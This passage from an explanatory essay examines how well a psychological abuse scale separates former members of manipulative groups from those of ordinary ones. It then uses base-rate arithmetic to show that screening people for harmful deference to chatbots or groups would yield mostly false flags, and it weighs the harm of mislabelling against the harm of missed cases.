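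Later researchers compared former members of different kinds of groups. In a master's thesis that Chambers and colleagues describe, Donna Adams found much higher scores among former members of a controversial church than among former members of a mainstream campus ministry. In the fullest test, a Spanish study titled *Fiabilidad Test-Retest y Validez Diagnóstica* (2012), Almendros, Carrobles and colleagues gave the scale to 101 people who said they had left manipulative groups and 38 who said they had left ordinary ones. With a cut-off of 81, the scale identified 92.1% of the 101 and wrongly flagged none of the 38. Lowering the cut-off to 76 raised those figures to 93.1% and 5.3%. When 50 of the former members answered again, on average 15 months later, their totals had changed little (a correlation of 0.86).

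These results are good, but the test was easy. The researchers counted people as true cases if they called their own former group manipulative, so the scale mostly reproduced an opinion they already held. Nobody in the study was a current member. A scale would be most useful in harder cases, such as a contented member of a harsh group or an angry former member of a mild one. The comparison group also had only 38 people, so finding no false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

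A total score can also hide very high ratings on one part of the scale. Suppose a member gives the top rating, 5, to all seven statements on compliance and rates the other 21 "not characteristic", which scores 2. The total is 35 + 42 = 77, below the original midpoint, although the leaders dictate almost everything the member does. The International Cultic Studies Association (ICSA) gives a lower cut-off, above 74, for a revised version of the scale. But ICSA's *gpa modifications and development* also warns that nobody should use the scores to classify groups. The scale would not work well for a lone chatbot user, who has no group to live with or recruit for.

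### Screening for a rare problem

Suppose someone nevertheless built a screen for harmful deference that worked about as well as the Spanish scale did, catching 90% of true cases and wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. Now suppose a company used it on 100,000 people, of whom 1 in 1,000 was affected. The screen would catch 90 of the 100 true cases. It would also flag 4,995 of the 99,900 people who were fine. The share of flagged people who really had the problem would be

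90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

The screen would be wrong about more than 98 of every 100 people it flagged because the problem is rare, not because the screen is badly designed. The same screen would look excellent in a group where the problem was common.

| How common the problem is | Share of flagged people who have it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% |
| 73 in 100, as in the Spanish study | 98% |

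The rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption. Tinelli, Destratis and colleagues (2026) report in *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?* that the latest systematic estimate for abusive groups is nearly 20 years old. It found that more than 2.5 million people in North America had been involved, and they know of no figures for Europe. For chatbots, Sharma and colleagues' rate of about one severe case of potential reality distortion in 1,300 applies to conversations. Converting it into a share of users would require knowing how many such conversations each person had.

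A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Giving the 5,085 flagged people an equally accurate test of this kind would leave 81 true cases and about 250 false ones, so about 24% of those still flagged would have the problem. A second questionnaire about the same feelings would do worse, because a person who misreads one will probably misread the other. An interview with a relative, or a review of the chat logs with the user's consent, would be more likely to catch mistakes that a second questionnaire would miss.

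### False labels and missed cases

Whether 1.8% is good enough depends on what happens to the people a screen flags. In the example, it wrongly flags 55.5 people for each true case it catches. Acting on the flags therefore does more good than harm only if the action helps each true case more than 55 times as much as it hurts each person flagged by mistake. A message suggesting a break, or a question about whether the user has talked to a friend, might pass that test, since it takes only a few seconds of a wrongly flagged person's time. Reporting people to their employer or taking them to hospital would not pass it.

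Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, warn that labelling heavy chatbot use an addiction could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation. They count at least four scales of "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on criteria for drug and alcohol disorders, and find no robust evidence that heavy users have lost control or can no longer function. Their point is about addiction, and people can be badly misled by a chatbot without being addicted to it. But the label "cult" has done damage before by helping to justify forcible deprogramming, and labels can also discourage sensible deference. A forecaster who avoided AI models for fear of seeming gullible would give people on the coast worse warnings.

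Failing to recognise a cult can do more harm per person than wrongly labelling a group as one. *Psychological Distress in Former Members of the International Churches of Christ* (Malinoski, Langone and Lynn, 1999) compared 15 people who had left that church, which many consider a cult, with 42 people who were either former Catholics or graduates of a campus ministry. Five of the 15 had moderate to severe symptoms of depression, compared with one of the 42. Two-thirds of the 15 had sought counselling after leaving. But more than half had also sought help before they joined, compared with 9% of the ministry's graduates, so the study cannot show how much of the distress the church caused. The former members needed help whatever the cause, and someone who worried only about false labels might not have offered it.

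Professionals may overlook people who do not fit their picture of a victim. Tinelli and colleagues surveyed 232 Italian psychologists and psychology graduates, and half said they knew little or nothing about abusive groups. When asked to describe members, 65% of those who answered mentioned fragility, weakness or something similar. Research does not support the idea that everyone who joins was already ill, and a confident engineer with a good job may be in as much trouble as someone who seems fragile.

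Screening individuals would not have exposed the problem at the Post Office, because the faults lay in its software and its management. The Post Office could have tested itself by creating false shortfalls in dummy accounts and counting how often its investigators blamed the computer and how often they blamed the subpostmaster. This test requires no questionnaire and labels nobody, and investigators who failed it could have found out before anyone went to prison.
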